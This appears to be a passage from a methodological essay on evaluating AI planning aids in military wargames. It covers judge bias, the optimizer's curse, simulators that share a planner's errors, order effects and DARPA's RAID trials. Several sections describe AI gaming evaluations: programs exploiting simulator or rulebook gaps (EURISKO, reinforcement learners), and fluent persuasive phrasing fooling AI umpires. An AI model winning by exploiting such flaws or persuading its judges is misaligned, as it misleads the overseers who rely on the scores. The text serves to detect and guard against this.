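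The total number of successes can stay almost the same even when many individual results change. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures, so the total rose by only eight. An organizer who checked only the overall pass rate would see almost no difference, even if most of the gains had gone to one side.

The models' answers also didn't show which rulings were doubtful. The models on the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Rulings on which they disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook than the rest.

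Epstein stresses that consistent rulings are not necessarily accurate, and the test does not show which rulings were right. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it bases the target on the player's own claim and adds a bonus worth five percentage points for each argument in favor beyond the number against, up to three. A language model that lists three more advantages than drawbacks would therefore gain 15 percentage points over a terse officer with the same plan.

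Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs wargames and could profit if the paper's recommendations were adopted, and the test used the consultancy's own software. Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text, and one version of it was also among the umpires. The paper discloses all this. The main result is still plausible, because an umpire's rulings should vary less when they start from a fixed number, but the exact percentages come from one exercise and may not hold for military plans. Epstein proposed a check in which two human wargamers would rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's rulings, but it had not taken place when the paper appeared.

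AI judges can also be biased in ways that matter when one of the planners is an AI. Research that Epstein reviews found that they favor longer answers, answers in certain positions and text that they wrote themselves. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models as umpires of a role-playing game and found that players' persuasive phrasing led to wrong rulings in roughly 8 to 10 percent of cases. Arguments that only sounded logical worked best, and newer models were not reliably harder to fool. A planning model that writes fluent justifications could therefore win points from a judging model without having a better plan.

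Still, one advantage of AI judges is that their biases are easier to measure than a human judge's. An experimenter can give a model the same plan twice, in different formats or under different authors' names, and the first judgment won't affect the second, whereas a human judge would recognize the plan.

### Safeguards

Blind grading comes first because it deals with several biases at once. Disguising human plans as machine plans and machine plans as human ones, as CADET's developers did, also lets researchers see how much the format affects the grades. Blinding is harder in live play, where umpires may hear the players talking. The players could send written orders through a clerk who puts them all into the same format, or a second group of umpires who never met the players could rule again on the written moves.

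Several judges should assess each plan independently. CADET's packages received fewer than two assessments each on average, so one harsh colonel could greatly lower a plan's score. If the scatter of two points came entirely from differences between judges, the average of nine judges' scores would scatter by only about 0.7 points. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share, such as one from learning the same doctrine, so the panel should include people from outside the program and from the other services in the scenario.

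The organizers should publish how well the graders agreed, but raw percentages can mislead. Suppose two graders each call 90 of 100 plans viable and give the same verdict on 84 of the 100. If they had each passed 90 percent of plans at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is 2 divided by 18, or 0.11, which is very poor. The problem is worst when nearly every plan passes, as with the winning tool at DASH-3. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the graders were accurate, since they can share a mistake.

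Before anyone sees a plan, the organizers should also settle the rubric, the written list of what earns and loses points. For the airbase, they would define a viable plan, decide how to treat a plan that omits the refueling order, and set the penalty for risking an aircraft. They should choose the main comparison at the same time. Otherwise they could wait for the results and pick whichever comparison suited them, as the CADET grades would have allowed.

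Epstein suggests separating what a fixed calculation can check from what needs judgment, and reporting how much of the score comes from each. If fuel, range and timing make up 85 percent of the score, replacing the judge can change it by at most 15 percentage points. The organizers should also report how many rulings each main conclusion depends on. In Epstein's exercise, one published finding depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in every repeat run. Another depended on 190 rulings, and its frequency changed in only one repeat run, in a single game.

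Organizers can easily check whether they hid the source of the plans well enough by asking the judges, after grading, to guess which ones came from the software. If half the plans are the software's and the judges guess right much more than half the time, the disguise failed, and their opinion of software may have affected the grades.

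## When the simulator shares the AI's assumptions

A panel of officers may be prejudiced against software or impressed by neat typing. Letting a simulation compute the score removes both problems, but the simulation may contain the same mistakes as the AI.

The AI chooses a plan using a planning model, and a simulator then scores that plan. Both the model and the simulator simplify reality, so both contain errors. Unrelated errors in the simulator don't particularly favor the plans that the AI overrates. But if an error they share leads the AI to choose a plan, the simulator also scores that plan too highly.

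In the airbase example, suppose that the AI and the simulator take their refueling times from the same table. The table lists one hour per fighter for the ground crew at South, but that crew really needs two. Leaving Red's missiles aside, Plan B (two fighters to North, one to South) appears to have all three fighters ready after 150 minutes. In reality the fighter at South needs 160 minutes, so Plan B has only two ready by then, the same as Plan A, which sends all three to North. The AI recommends Plan B, and the simulator also shows it ahead by one fighter. A planner who knew about the slow crew and chose Plan A would lose in the simulation, although the two plans really do equally well.

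The opposite error would not have helped the AI in this way. If the table had given South's crew three hours, the AI would have avoided South. Searching for the best-looking plan tends to select plans that errors make look better than they are.

### Ten equally good plans

Suppose an AI compares ten plans, each really worth 50 points. Its planning model rates each one at 50 plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the ratings fall between 40 and 60. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated plan gets an average rating of about 65.4, though it is no better than the other nine.

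If the same model also judges the plan, it repeats its rating of 65.4. An independent simulator's errors are as likely to lower the plan's score as to raise it, so the plan scores 50 on average. Most real cases probably lie in between. The correlation r between the two sets of errors ranges from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If the simulator's errors are as large as the planning model's, it overrates the chosen plan on average by r times as much as the planning model does, which gives an average score of 50 + 15.4r.

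A crew that chooses among the same ten plans for reasons unrelated to the simulator's errors will score 50 on average. A simulator that fully shares the AI's assumptions would put the AI 15 points ahead of that crew, even though the AI's plan is no better. The AI could even win with a worse plan. If the crew's plan were truly worth 55, the AI would still score higher on average whenever the correlation exceeded about one-third.

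The advantage also grows with the number of plans the AI considers. Two companies' tools at DASH-2 generated about 300 plans per problem, so the table includes that number.

| Correlation of errors | Best of 3 plans | Best of 10 plans | Best of 300 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| 1 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

Every plan in the table is truly worth 50. Searching harder raises the score without improving the plan.

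### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, described the inflated rating in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the choice favors overestimates. In their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

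A business that chooses a project this way learns of its mistake when the returns come in. In an exercise that uses the planning model to score the plan as well, nothing reveals the overestimate, and it goes into the report as the result.

The expected disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* that it shrinks as the plans' true values move apart. This makes sense because a plan that is much better than the rest will usually win on merit.

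Suppose the true values of the ten plans also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The AI's top-rated plan will have an average rating of about 72 and an average true value of about 61. The AI's search is now useful, since a plan picked at random would be worth only 50 on average. But if a crew chooses from the same ten plans, with errors as large as the AI's but independent of them, its choice will also be worth about 61. The crew and the AI are equally good planners, yet a simulator identical to the AI's planning model will score the AI at about 72 and the crew at about 61.

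Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how good the options usually are. Here the right correction moves every rating halfway toward the average of 50, which lowers the AI's 72 to 61. The correction requires knowing roughly how large the model's errors are. A company can learn this from hundreds of past projects, but a military has few wars to check a combat model against.

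### Inverse crimes and identical twins

Other fields have names for the mistake of testing a method against its own assumptions. In an inverse problem, researchers work out a cause from its effects, such as the position of a hidden object from the waves it reflects. They often test a method on artificial data by choosing a position, computing the waves an object there would reflect, and checking whether the method recovers the position.

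The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" for testing a method on artificial data computed with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) reports that they insisted that the program generating the data have "no connection" to the one under test. The textbook chapter *1D convolution* warns that merely using the same computational grid to generate and interpret the data can produce a perfect reconstruction when the data contain no noise. It calls such studies "inconclusive at best", because real measurements always contain noise and real models are never exact. The chapter still recommends starting with simulated data, because they make programming mistakes much easier to find.

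Weather forecasters have a similar problem when they want to know whether a proposed satellite would improve forecasts. They run a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, treat it as the real weather, and compute what the satellite would have observed. They then feed those observations to a forecasting model and measure how well it predicts the simulated weather.

Meteorologists call a test an identical twin experiment when the same model produces both the simulated weather and the forecast. Such tests tend to make forecasts look too good. If the model moves storms too slowly, for example, the simulated storms will be slow too, and the forecast will put them in the right place. In a fraternal twin experiment, a different model produces the weather, so the forecast is subject to errors like those it would have in reality. The two models may still be related, because modeling groups borrow one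 another's equations and code.

In weather research, an identical twin experiment uses the same model to simulate the weather and to forecast it. An exercise is similar when the AI plans with the same program that scores the plans. The human planners have to compete without that program.

### Shared data and equations

A planning model and the simulator that judges its plans can share errors because their developers used the same sources, even if the developers never met. For example, both teams might take a missile's range from the same intelligence estimate or model ground combat with the same formulas.

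Many combat models descend from Lanchester's equations, which calculate how fast two forces destroy each other from their numbers and firepower. Gallitelli's review of AI in military planning, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), cites South African operations researchers who had serious doubts about applying this theory to real battles, although wargames often use it. Gallitelli also lists factors that are hard to quantify in such models, including morale, leadership, surprise and the will to fight. If the simulator and the AI both leave out the will to fight, the AI will get a good score for recommending an attack on a small but determined enemy.

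Gallitelli retells an old Pentagon joke in which officials in 1967 fed a computer every number they had on ships, tanks, helicopters and ammunition, and asked when the United States would win in Vietnam. After the weekend, they found a card that read, "You won in 1965." A second computer with the same numbers would presumably have given the same answer, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

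A South Korean proposal, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), would build this kind of sharing into planning. AI would generate many courses of action for a unit, such as a battalion ordered to capture a hill and a road. An AI wargaming model would then play each one against the most likely enemy plan and estimate its chance of success and its losses. The system would recommend the plan with the best results.

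In these simulated battles, a generative model uses doctrine and terrain to estimate enemy positions where scouts and sensors have found nothing. For instance, it places command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack. Park and colleagues suggest that the same AI model could produce both the friendly plans and the enemy's, once it has been trained on enemy doctrine. If the enemy abandons its doctrine and puts its command post in a village, the AI will plan against the wrong positions, and the wargaming model will test the plan against those same positions.

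The design is still a sensible way to choose a plan, because any planner has to rely on some model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate predictions about the enemy can lead to serious errors, and they want the software to explain its results so that commanders can question them. But it would be a mistake to cite the winning plan's estimated chance of success as evidence that the system works. Park and colleagues also believe that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has the necessary data. If so, the winner would be the best of a very large number, and its estimate would probably be much too high.

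Tools that combine planning and simulation are becoming easier to use. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes one that connects language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework widely used by US defense analysts. Planners can explore courses of action in ordinary language while the simulation calculates the physical results. This could help a staff find a better plan. But if a staff used the tool to choose a plan and the organizers then scored that plan in AFSIM with the same data, the score would be inflated in the way the calculation shows.

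### Training inside the test

An AI can also learn a simulator's errors by practicing in it. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated game many times and gradually learns to repeat the moves that earn high scores. It can do this without being given the simulator's equations. If the simulator makes tanks nearly invisible in forests, the program will learn to hide tanks there, whether or not this would work in reality.

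Some of the programs in an early test of a language model as a military planner could have done this. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory used COA-GPT, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to write courses of action for a battle in the video game StarCraft II. They had adapted the game so that its units resembled tanks, infantry and aircraft. Blue gained points for crossing a river and destroying enemy units, and lost points for its own losses. Goecks and Waytowich reported that COA-GPT did better than reinforcement-learning programs that had trained in the game.

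COA-GPT's result in that comparison is more impressive because the losing programs had learned the scenario by playing it and GPT-4 had not. GPT-4's training data surely included a good deal about StarCraft, though, and its instructions described the units. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test shows why the kind of AI matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. Training in the simulator used for the test is a serious worry for a program that has played a million simulated battles, but less so for a language model given the scenario for the first time.

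The judging simulator limits what a test of either type of program can show. StarCraft's rules determined who won each fight, so the test could show only that COA-GPT's plans worked under those rules.

Some companies sell simulators for this kind of training. HexWar's *Company Commander AI* advertises a wargame engine to military schools and researchers as a "ground truth" environment for training AI. A game engine is convenient for training because it keeps perfect records and allows repeated replays, but it can provide ground truth only about the game.

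### Rules that reality lacks

EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is a classic case of software that won by finding gaps in the rules. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO spent many nights designing fleets and simulating battles under the published rules, and Lenat reviewed the results in the mornings. Most other players relied on large, powerful ships, but EURISKO's fleet of mostly slow ships with many small weapons won the tournament.

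The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to make mobility more important. Lenat ran EURISKO on the new rules and won again, this time with a fleet that could stay mobile by destroying its own damaged ships. The organizers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat entered a third time, and he withdrew.

EURISKO planned its fleets with the same rulebook that the tournament used to judge battles, so both had the same errors. The win was still fair, because the tournament tested who could design the best fleet under those rules, and any player could read them. But the victory did not show that EURISKO understood naval warfare. Lenat estimated his own share of the credit for the first win at about 60 percent and the program's at 40 percent.

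It can be hard to tell whether a surprising plan exploits a flaw in the simulator or reveals something true about war. Real navies have sometimes sunk their own crippled ships so that the rest of the fleet could get away. But they first have to rescue the crews, a delay that the Traveller rules left out. An organizer who sees such a plan should ask what makes it work and whether that would also hold in a real war. The organizer can't tell from the plan's score, because both kinds of plan score well.

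In 2020 DARPA started Gamebreaker, a program to look for such weaknesses. It paid teams to build AI that could work out what keeps a commercial video game balanced, then find the tactics or rule changes that would most upset that balance. DARPA hoped to use the same methods later on military wargames. Exercise organizers could use this kind of AI to search a simulator for winning tricks, then fix the rules behind the unrealistic ones before planners compete. If they skipped this step and entered the same AI as a contestant, they could easily mistake its exploitation of software flaws for military skill.

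### The opponent in Mindgame

The Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament raises the question of how its AI opponent learned to play. The tournament was scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, using Command Professional Edition, the professional version of a commercial wargame. In the announcement that Harper quotes, officials said that the AI is not scripted and uses game theory to "generate, evaluate, and adapt courses of action" during the game.

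Strategy Robot developed the AI. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded the company to build on Libratus, a program that plays high-stakes poker. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company a $10 million contract to apply the same methods to military simulations. The approach is natural because poker and war both involve hidden information. But the rules of poker are fully known, so a program that has learned them has a perfect model for planning.

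To evaluate its options in Mindgame, the AI needs to predict what each one would lead to. Command itself would be the most convenient source of predictions, since it can run at high speed without graphics. In 2021 a Pentagon innovation office chose a commercial version of Command for a challenge to develop AI agents (NSIN 2021). Harper does not report whether Strategy Robot trained its AI in Command, lets it look ahead with Command during play, or built a separate model.

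This hardly matters for the tournament's stated purpose, because the Marine Corps wants a demanding adversary, and an opponent that exploits every quirk of the software can still force people to think. Some of the human players may also know those quirks from years of playing, and the human players will have a language model to help them review their games and learn as the tournament goes on. But if the AI wins, how Strategy Robot built it will matter a good deal, because a win by an AI that had never used Command would be better evidence of general planning skill than a win by one that had practiced in it millions of times.

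### When sharing does no harm

A shared simulator gives the AI no false advantage if it is accurate. In the calculation, the inflated score comes entirely from the judging simulator's errors, so without them the AI's plan would score its true value, however closely the two models resembled each other.

A simulated board game has the same rules as the real one, so an AI can be tested fairly in the game it trained on. Researchers from four US universities built Ataraxos, an AI for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of each other's pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself and then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws. The result is excellent evidence that Ataraxos plays Stratego better than Niemeijer.

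Parts of a military exercise are also like this. Both sides at DASH-3 received the same spreadsheets of unclassified, approximate weapons data. If the graders checked plans against those spreadsheets, the figures were correct by definition within the exercise and gave neither side a false advantage. Flying times and fuel consumption are also well understood outside the exercise, but an enemy commander's reaction to a landing is not.

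Wirgin defends the inverse crime with the related argument that insisting on a different model can make a good method look bad, because the different model may be the wrong one. In one of his examples, the true relation between a quantity and its measurement includes a squared term, but the method under test assumes a straight line. If the quantity is 0.4, the measurement is 0.4 plus half of 0.4 squared, or 0.48. The method returns 0.48, which is 20 percent too high, while a method with the right formula would return 0.4. Likewise, an AI with an accurate planning model would lose points in a crude judging simulator, and the organizers would be wrong to blame the AI.

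Wirgin also shows that a method can fail even when the models match. If a researcher tries to locate a mirror from a wave of a single frequency, infinitely many positions fit the data equally well. Testing the method on its own model reveals this flaw with little effort. Similarly, an AI planner that performs badly in its own planning model has a problem that is better found before paying for a full exercise. A shared simulator is therefore a reasonable first test, as long as other tests follow.

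A shared simulator is fairer if the crew can also try out its plans there before choosing, because its score will then be inflated too. But the AI's score will be inflated more if it tests more plans. In the example with ten equal plans, a crew that had time to test three would average 58.5, compared with 65.4 for an AI that tested all ten and 78.8 for one that tested 300.

The organizers could allow both sides the same number of trials. That would remove the AI's false advantage, but also a real one, its ability to examine far more options than people can. The limit is unfair to the AI if the simulator is accurate, but if it isn't, much of the benefit of the AI's extra search comes from the simulator's errors. With or without the limit, both sides' scores would be too high, so even a fair contest would poorly predict how the plans would do in a war.

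### A second simulator and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to score the plans again in a second simulator that the AI's developers have never used. In the earlier example, an AI and a crew both chose plans truly worth 61, but the AI's own model scored the AI's plan at 72. An independent simulator would score both plans at about 61, showing that the AI's lead was false. The crew's plan needs rescoring too, because if both scores fell by 11 points, the second simulator might just be harsher.

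Simulators with different names can still share the same errors. If the second simulator's errors correlated with the planning model's at 0.5, the AI would still score about 66, five points more than an equally good crew. The organizers should ask where each simulator got its data and equations, and prefer one from another service or an allied country. They should also expect the simulators to disagree. When two simulators rank the same plans differently, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out why may teach the organizers more than the contest does.

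A cheaper option is to alter the first simulator. Matrix Pro Sims advertises a fully editable database for its *Command Professional Edition*, so organizers of a tournament like Mindgame could change a missile's range or a radar's sensitivity. To keep the contest fair, they would tell both sides beforehand that the range lies between, say, 80 and 120 kilometers, and draw the actual value only after both had submitted their plans. A plan that keeps every ship exactly 101 kilometers from the enemy would fail about half the time, while a plan with a wider margin would still work. Drawing the value late keeps an AI from tailoring its plan to it. The Traveller organizers published their new rules in advance, so EURISKO could search them as thoroughly as the old ones.

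Changing the numbers does not reveal what the simulator leaves out. If it contains no missiles, there is no range to alter.

Testing an AI on new scenarios reveals whether it has memorized particular battles. A reinforcement-learning program that has played one river crossing a million times may have learned little except where the enemy hides on that map, and moving the battle to a different river would expose this. But the new battle would still follow the same rules, so a program that had learned to exploit a flaw in how the simulator models forests would keep winning on other forested maps.

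The weakest part of a planning model is often its assumptions about the enemy, and a human opponent who is free to do anything can attack them. In the system that Park and colleagues propose, the simulated enemy follows its doctrine, but a human red cell could deliberately depart from it. Human opponents differ in skill and luck, so each plan would need to face several of them. They should not know whether they are playing against a person or an AI.

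Even a free opponent can do only what the software allows. If the simulator has no missiles, Red cannot fire one, however obvious the opportunity. The white cell could let Red announce such a move anyway and decide the result by hand. This brings back the problems of human umpires but may be worth it, because a human umpire can notice that something is missing from the simulator.

Meteorologists also check the whole test against reality. Before they trust a simulated experiment about a future satellite, they run the same experiment for instruments that already exist. If the simulation shows that an existing satellite improves forecasts twice as much as it really does, they know that the method is too optimistic and by how much. Wargamers could similarly have the simulator score plans that units have already carried out in live exercises, then compare the scores with the results that instruments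 recorded. For narrow tasks, they can sometimes test the AI itself outside the simulator, as DARPA did when it flew an air-combat AI in a real jet. Nobody can test a plan for a whole campaign this way, so its score will always depend partly on unchecked assumptions.

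## Learning, order and chance

Even a perfectly accurate simulator can't guarantee a fair comparison, because luck decides some games and because players, opponents and developers all learn during a series of games. Their learning distorts the result in different directions.

Players learn details of the scenario, such as that a bridge is down or that Red likes to attack from the west, and use them in the next game with or without the aid. This favors whichever condition comes second. Players also have to learn the aid itself, so a crew still hunting for the right menu makes it look worse than it would after a month's use. Practice can also hurt performance. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) looks back on DARPA's experiments with RAID, the aid whose advice commanders had to follow. Human staffs in those games often applied a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted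 evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the enemy changed tactics.

Opponents who learn the scenario make later games harder for Blue, with or without the aid. They may also learn how the aid tends to plan. If ten crews each play once with the aid and once without, Red sees each crew's own planning once but the aid's planning ten times, and will probably notice if the aid always hides its reserve behind the same hill. The aid's scores then fall as the series goes on. This decline may be acceptable if the question is how the aid would perform in a long war, because a real enemy would study it too.

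Developers who watch the games can fix whatever went wrong. This favors the aid because it raises scores only in later aided games. Some fixes improve the software in general, but others help only in the scenario the developers saw. At DASH-2, developers often sat next to the crews and could easily have made both kinds. *Framework for Understanding Experiment Design Validity* (Kass, 2009) recommends a fixed configuration, meaning that nobody changes the system under test between trials. If the aid is a language model that keeps notes from earlier sessions, keeping the configuration fixed also requires erasing those notes.

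### The order of the games

Suppose a crew scores 50 points in its first game without help. Practice adds 8 points to its second game, and the aid really adds 2. If the crew plays first without the aid and then with it, as at DASH-1, its score rises from 50 to 60 and the aid appears to add 10 points.

In a crossover design, half the crews play in the opposite order.

| Order | First game | Second game | Aided minus unaided |
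|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then aided | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Aided, then unaided | 52 | 58 | –6 |

The average of +10 and –6 is +2, the true value of the aid. Practice cancels out because it helps the aided game in one order and the unaided game in the other.

When only one order is practical, a guide to Marine Corps experiments by CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, recommends trying the new equipment first. Players will then have had more practice when they play without it, so if they still do better with the equipment, it must help. The guide adds that if they do better without it, the equipment helps less than one practice game does, and its benefit is probably negligible. Calling the benefit negligible seems too harsh, because many buyers would be glad of an aid worth 7 points, which in the example would lose by one.

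If there is only one crew, the organizers can vary the order in which it uses the systems across its games, but some orders offset the effect of practice better than others. Kass imagines two equally good systems and a unit whose score rises with practice from 1 on the first day to 4 on the fourth. If the unit uses the old system for two days and then the new one for two, the new system wins by 7 to 3. If the unit alternates the systems, starting with the old one, the new system still wins by 6 to 4, because each of its days comes after one of the old system's. The order old, new, new, old gives the correct result, a 5 to 5 tie.

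Even the order old, new, new, old is fair only if the unit improves steadily, and people often learn fastest at the start. If learning alone produced daily scores of 1, 4, 5 and 5, the new system would win by 9 to 6. A second unit that learned at the same pace but played new, old, old, new would cancel the error.

### When the first game teaches the answer

A crossover fails if playing with the aid changes how a crew later plays without it. Suppose an aid adds 10 points by finding a covered route into a city, and crews that have seen the route remember it. Crews that start without the aid score 50, then 68 with it, gaining 8 points from practice and 10 from the route. Crews that start with the aid score 60, then 68 without it, because they have practiced and still know the route. The aid therefore appears to lower their score by 8 points. The average of +18 and –8 is +5, half the aid's true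 effect.

The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* treats this as a carryover effect. A two-game crossover understates the aid's value by half of whatever benefit a crew carries over from using it. But if a crew gets used to having software do its arithmetic and then does it badly alone, the crossover will overstate the aid's value.

A new scenario for the second game makes it harder for crews to reuse their answer from the first, but one scenario may be easier than the other. The organizers then have to vary the order of the scenarios as well as the conditions, which takes at least four groups of crews. Software security researchers face a similar problem because experienced participants are hard to recruit. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha have worked out crossover designs for such studies that balance the order of scenarios.

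Another option is to give the aid to half the crews and never show it to the rest. This prevents carryover, but the two groups may differ in skill. They may also differ in motivation, which Kass lists as a separate threat. A crew that finds out it did not get the new software may work harder to compensate, or may resent this and work less.

No order of play can correct for learning that affects only the aided games, such as developers fixing the aid or Red becoming more familiar with it.

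### DARPA's RAID experiments

The best-documented attempt to deal with these problems is DARPA's RAID program (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which ran from 2004 to 2008. RAID predicted what an enemy in a city would do next and recommended how to respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the program's first two experiments, held in 2005. Kott managed the program for DARPA.

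In each game, a Blue commander led 18 four-soldier teams and five armored Stryker vehicles against 20 three-person teams of insurgents in a simulated city. Blue might have to protect four buildings, or rescue a downed aircrew and withdraw. It scored points for progress toward its objective and for killing insurgents, and lost points for civilian casualties and its own. A game took about two hours, with a pause every 15 minutes for new predictions.

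RAID made the predictions in half the games, and a staff of four (two specialists in operations and two in intelligence) made them in the other half. The experiment therefore compared software with human advisers, and did not test how a commander performs with neither.

Ownby and Kott arranged the games in pairs with the same mission, starting positions and commander. The two games were several days apart, sometimes with RAID first and sometimes with the staff first, and nobody told the commander which half of the pair it was. Five experienced wargamers played Red, using any tactics they liked. The organizers did not tell these players whether they were facing RAID or the staff, and the players said in exit interviews that they had been unable to tell. The white cell monitored all communications, and the organizers threw out a few contaminated pairs.

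Pairing removes the differences in skill between commanders and in difficulty between scenarios, and not telling Red when it faces software prevents it from playing differently. But because both games started from the same positions, a commander who recognized the scenario could reuse what had worked the first time, including a plan that RAID had suggested. The days between games made this less likely but did not rule it out. Red could have recognized the scenario too.

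Ownby and Kott do not say how many pairs had RAID first. Their second experiment had nine pairs, so the most even split possible was five to four. If practice were worth 8 points, as in the earlier example, having RAID second in five of the nine pairs would add 0.9 points to its average lead, and having it second in six would add 2.7.

### Eleven wins in 18 pairs

Across both experiments, RAID scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points and the staff averaged 72.3, with a standard deviation of 10. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81 percent.

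If RAID and the staff were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and RAID would win 11 or more out of 18 about 24 percent of the time. It would have needed 13 wins to bring that chance below the usual 5 percent threshold. If RAID had also lost two of the discarded pairs, its record would have been 11 wins in 20, and an equally good side would win at least that many by chance about 41 percent of the time. Organizers should therefore decide whether to discard a pair before they see its scores.

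The paper doesn't explain the figure of 81 percent, but a standard test gives the same result if 10 points is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. On that reading, RAID would lead by 3.2 points or more about 19 percent of the time even if it and the staff were equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.5 points in the staff's favor to about 11 in RAID's.

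Ownby and Kott write that there is statistically significant evidence that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's. The battle scores do not show this by the usual standard, for the same reason that the CADET experiment did not show equal quality. But DARPA's modest goal for this phase was for a small team with RAID to score as high as a larger team without it, and the results on that were encouraging. A commander at this level normally has no staff during a city fight, so software that came within a few points of four experienced advisers would be useful.

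### Better predictions, similar scores

RAID predicted enemy movements much better than the staff, whose predictions were off by twice the distance on average. In some games, RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. It also identified demoralized enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. The organizers could check this because they had assigned emotions to certain Red teams and asked those teams to log how they acted out the emotions.

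Feints were harder for both RAID and the staff to spot. Red attempted nine, and RAID spotted four while the staff spotted three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant. A full comparison would also count false alarms, because software that labelled every movement a feint would catch all nine.

Oddly, much better predictions of movement led to only slightly better scores. Perhaps a commander who can see every enemy team gains little from knowing where each will be in half an hour. Or perhaps the predictions helped a lot, but nine pairs were too few to show it.

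The commanders could see every enemy team because both sides had complete and accurate information throughout, as in chess. Ownby and Kott chose this partly to make the problem easier for software that was still immature. It also removed the uncertainty that experienced officers have learned to deal with. RAID could read only machine-readable data, so it was not given the garbled radio reports that a real staff has to interpret.

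Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The paper mentions no such rule for the staff's advice. If there was none, commanders could overrule the staff's mistakes but not RAID's.

The simulator may have favored RAID as well. RAID contained its own models of the weapons' range and lethality and of the terrain, down to doors and windows. Its developers also used the test simulator to observe both sides' capabilities and tactics. If combat in the simulator differed from real combat, the developers had time to adapt RAID to the difference before the staff started playing.

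### The later experiments

Later RAID experiments no longer provided complete information. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes series of 20 to 30 games in which Blue typically started with accurate reports on only about a fifth of Red's forces. The organizers also stopped using pairs, gave every game a different starting situation, and assigned the games to commanders and time slots at random. This kept commanders from learning the answer in one game and using it in another, but chance mattered more because a hard scenario counted against whichever side got it.

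RAID located hidden enemy teams more accurately than the staff did. The error was the smallest radius at which circles around all the estimated positions contained half of the enemy's actual positions. For RAID, 60 percent of estimates had an error of 76 meters or less, while for the staff, 60 percent were within 115 meters. About a third of RAID's estimates had an error of 50 meters or less, compared with a tenth of the staff's.

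Kott and Milks point out that this measure uses only the better half of each estimate, and that a cutoff of 60 percent instead of 50 could lead to significantly different conclusions. RAID's estimates also went into the log automatically, with a position for every minute, while the staff entered theirs by hand about every 15 minutes, so some of the staff's error may come from outdated positions.

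None of the published accounts of these later experiments compares battle scores with and without RAID. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer report that commanders scored higher when the estimates were more accurate, whoever made them. That is a reason to expect RAID to help, but easy games may produce both accurate estimates and high scores. In the magazine article *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008), Kott, the program's manager, writes that RAID was on average at least comparable to a competent staff in accuracy, and possibly much faster. The article also describes a trial with live troops at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in August 2007. The soldiers' feedback was encouraging, but the article mentions no comparison with a unit that lacked RAID.

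DARPA tested a new version of RAID about every six months and made funding for later phases depend on meeting set goals. This was probably a good way to build it, since Kott and Milks found that comparing it with people exposed its deficiencies and their causes. But each round also taught the developers more about the test. By the later rounds, it was hard to tell how much of RAID's accuracy came from modeling insurgents and how much from modeling the retired officers who played them in one particular simulator. A new red cell and a simulator the developers had never used would have helped separate the two.

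### Many plans from one team

Plans from the same crew tend to do well or badly together, as do plans for the same problem. Suppose one crew's leader in the airbase example distrusts the airfield at South, so all 25 of the crew's plans avoid it. Grading all 25 reveals a lot about this crew but little about crews in general.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. If each team produces m plans and the correlation is r, dividing the total number of plans by 1 + (m – 1)r gives the number of independent plans that would carry as much information.

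| Crews | Plans per crew | Total plans | Equivalent independent plans if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 17 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |

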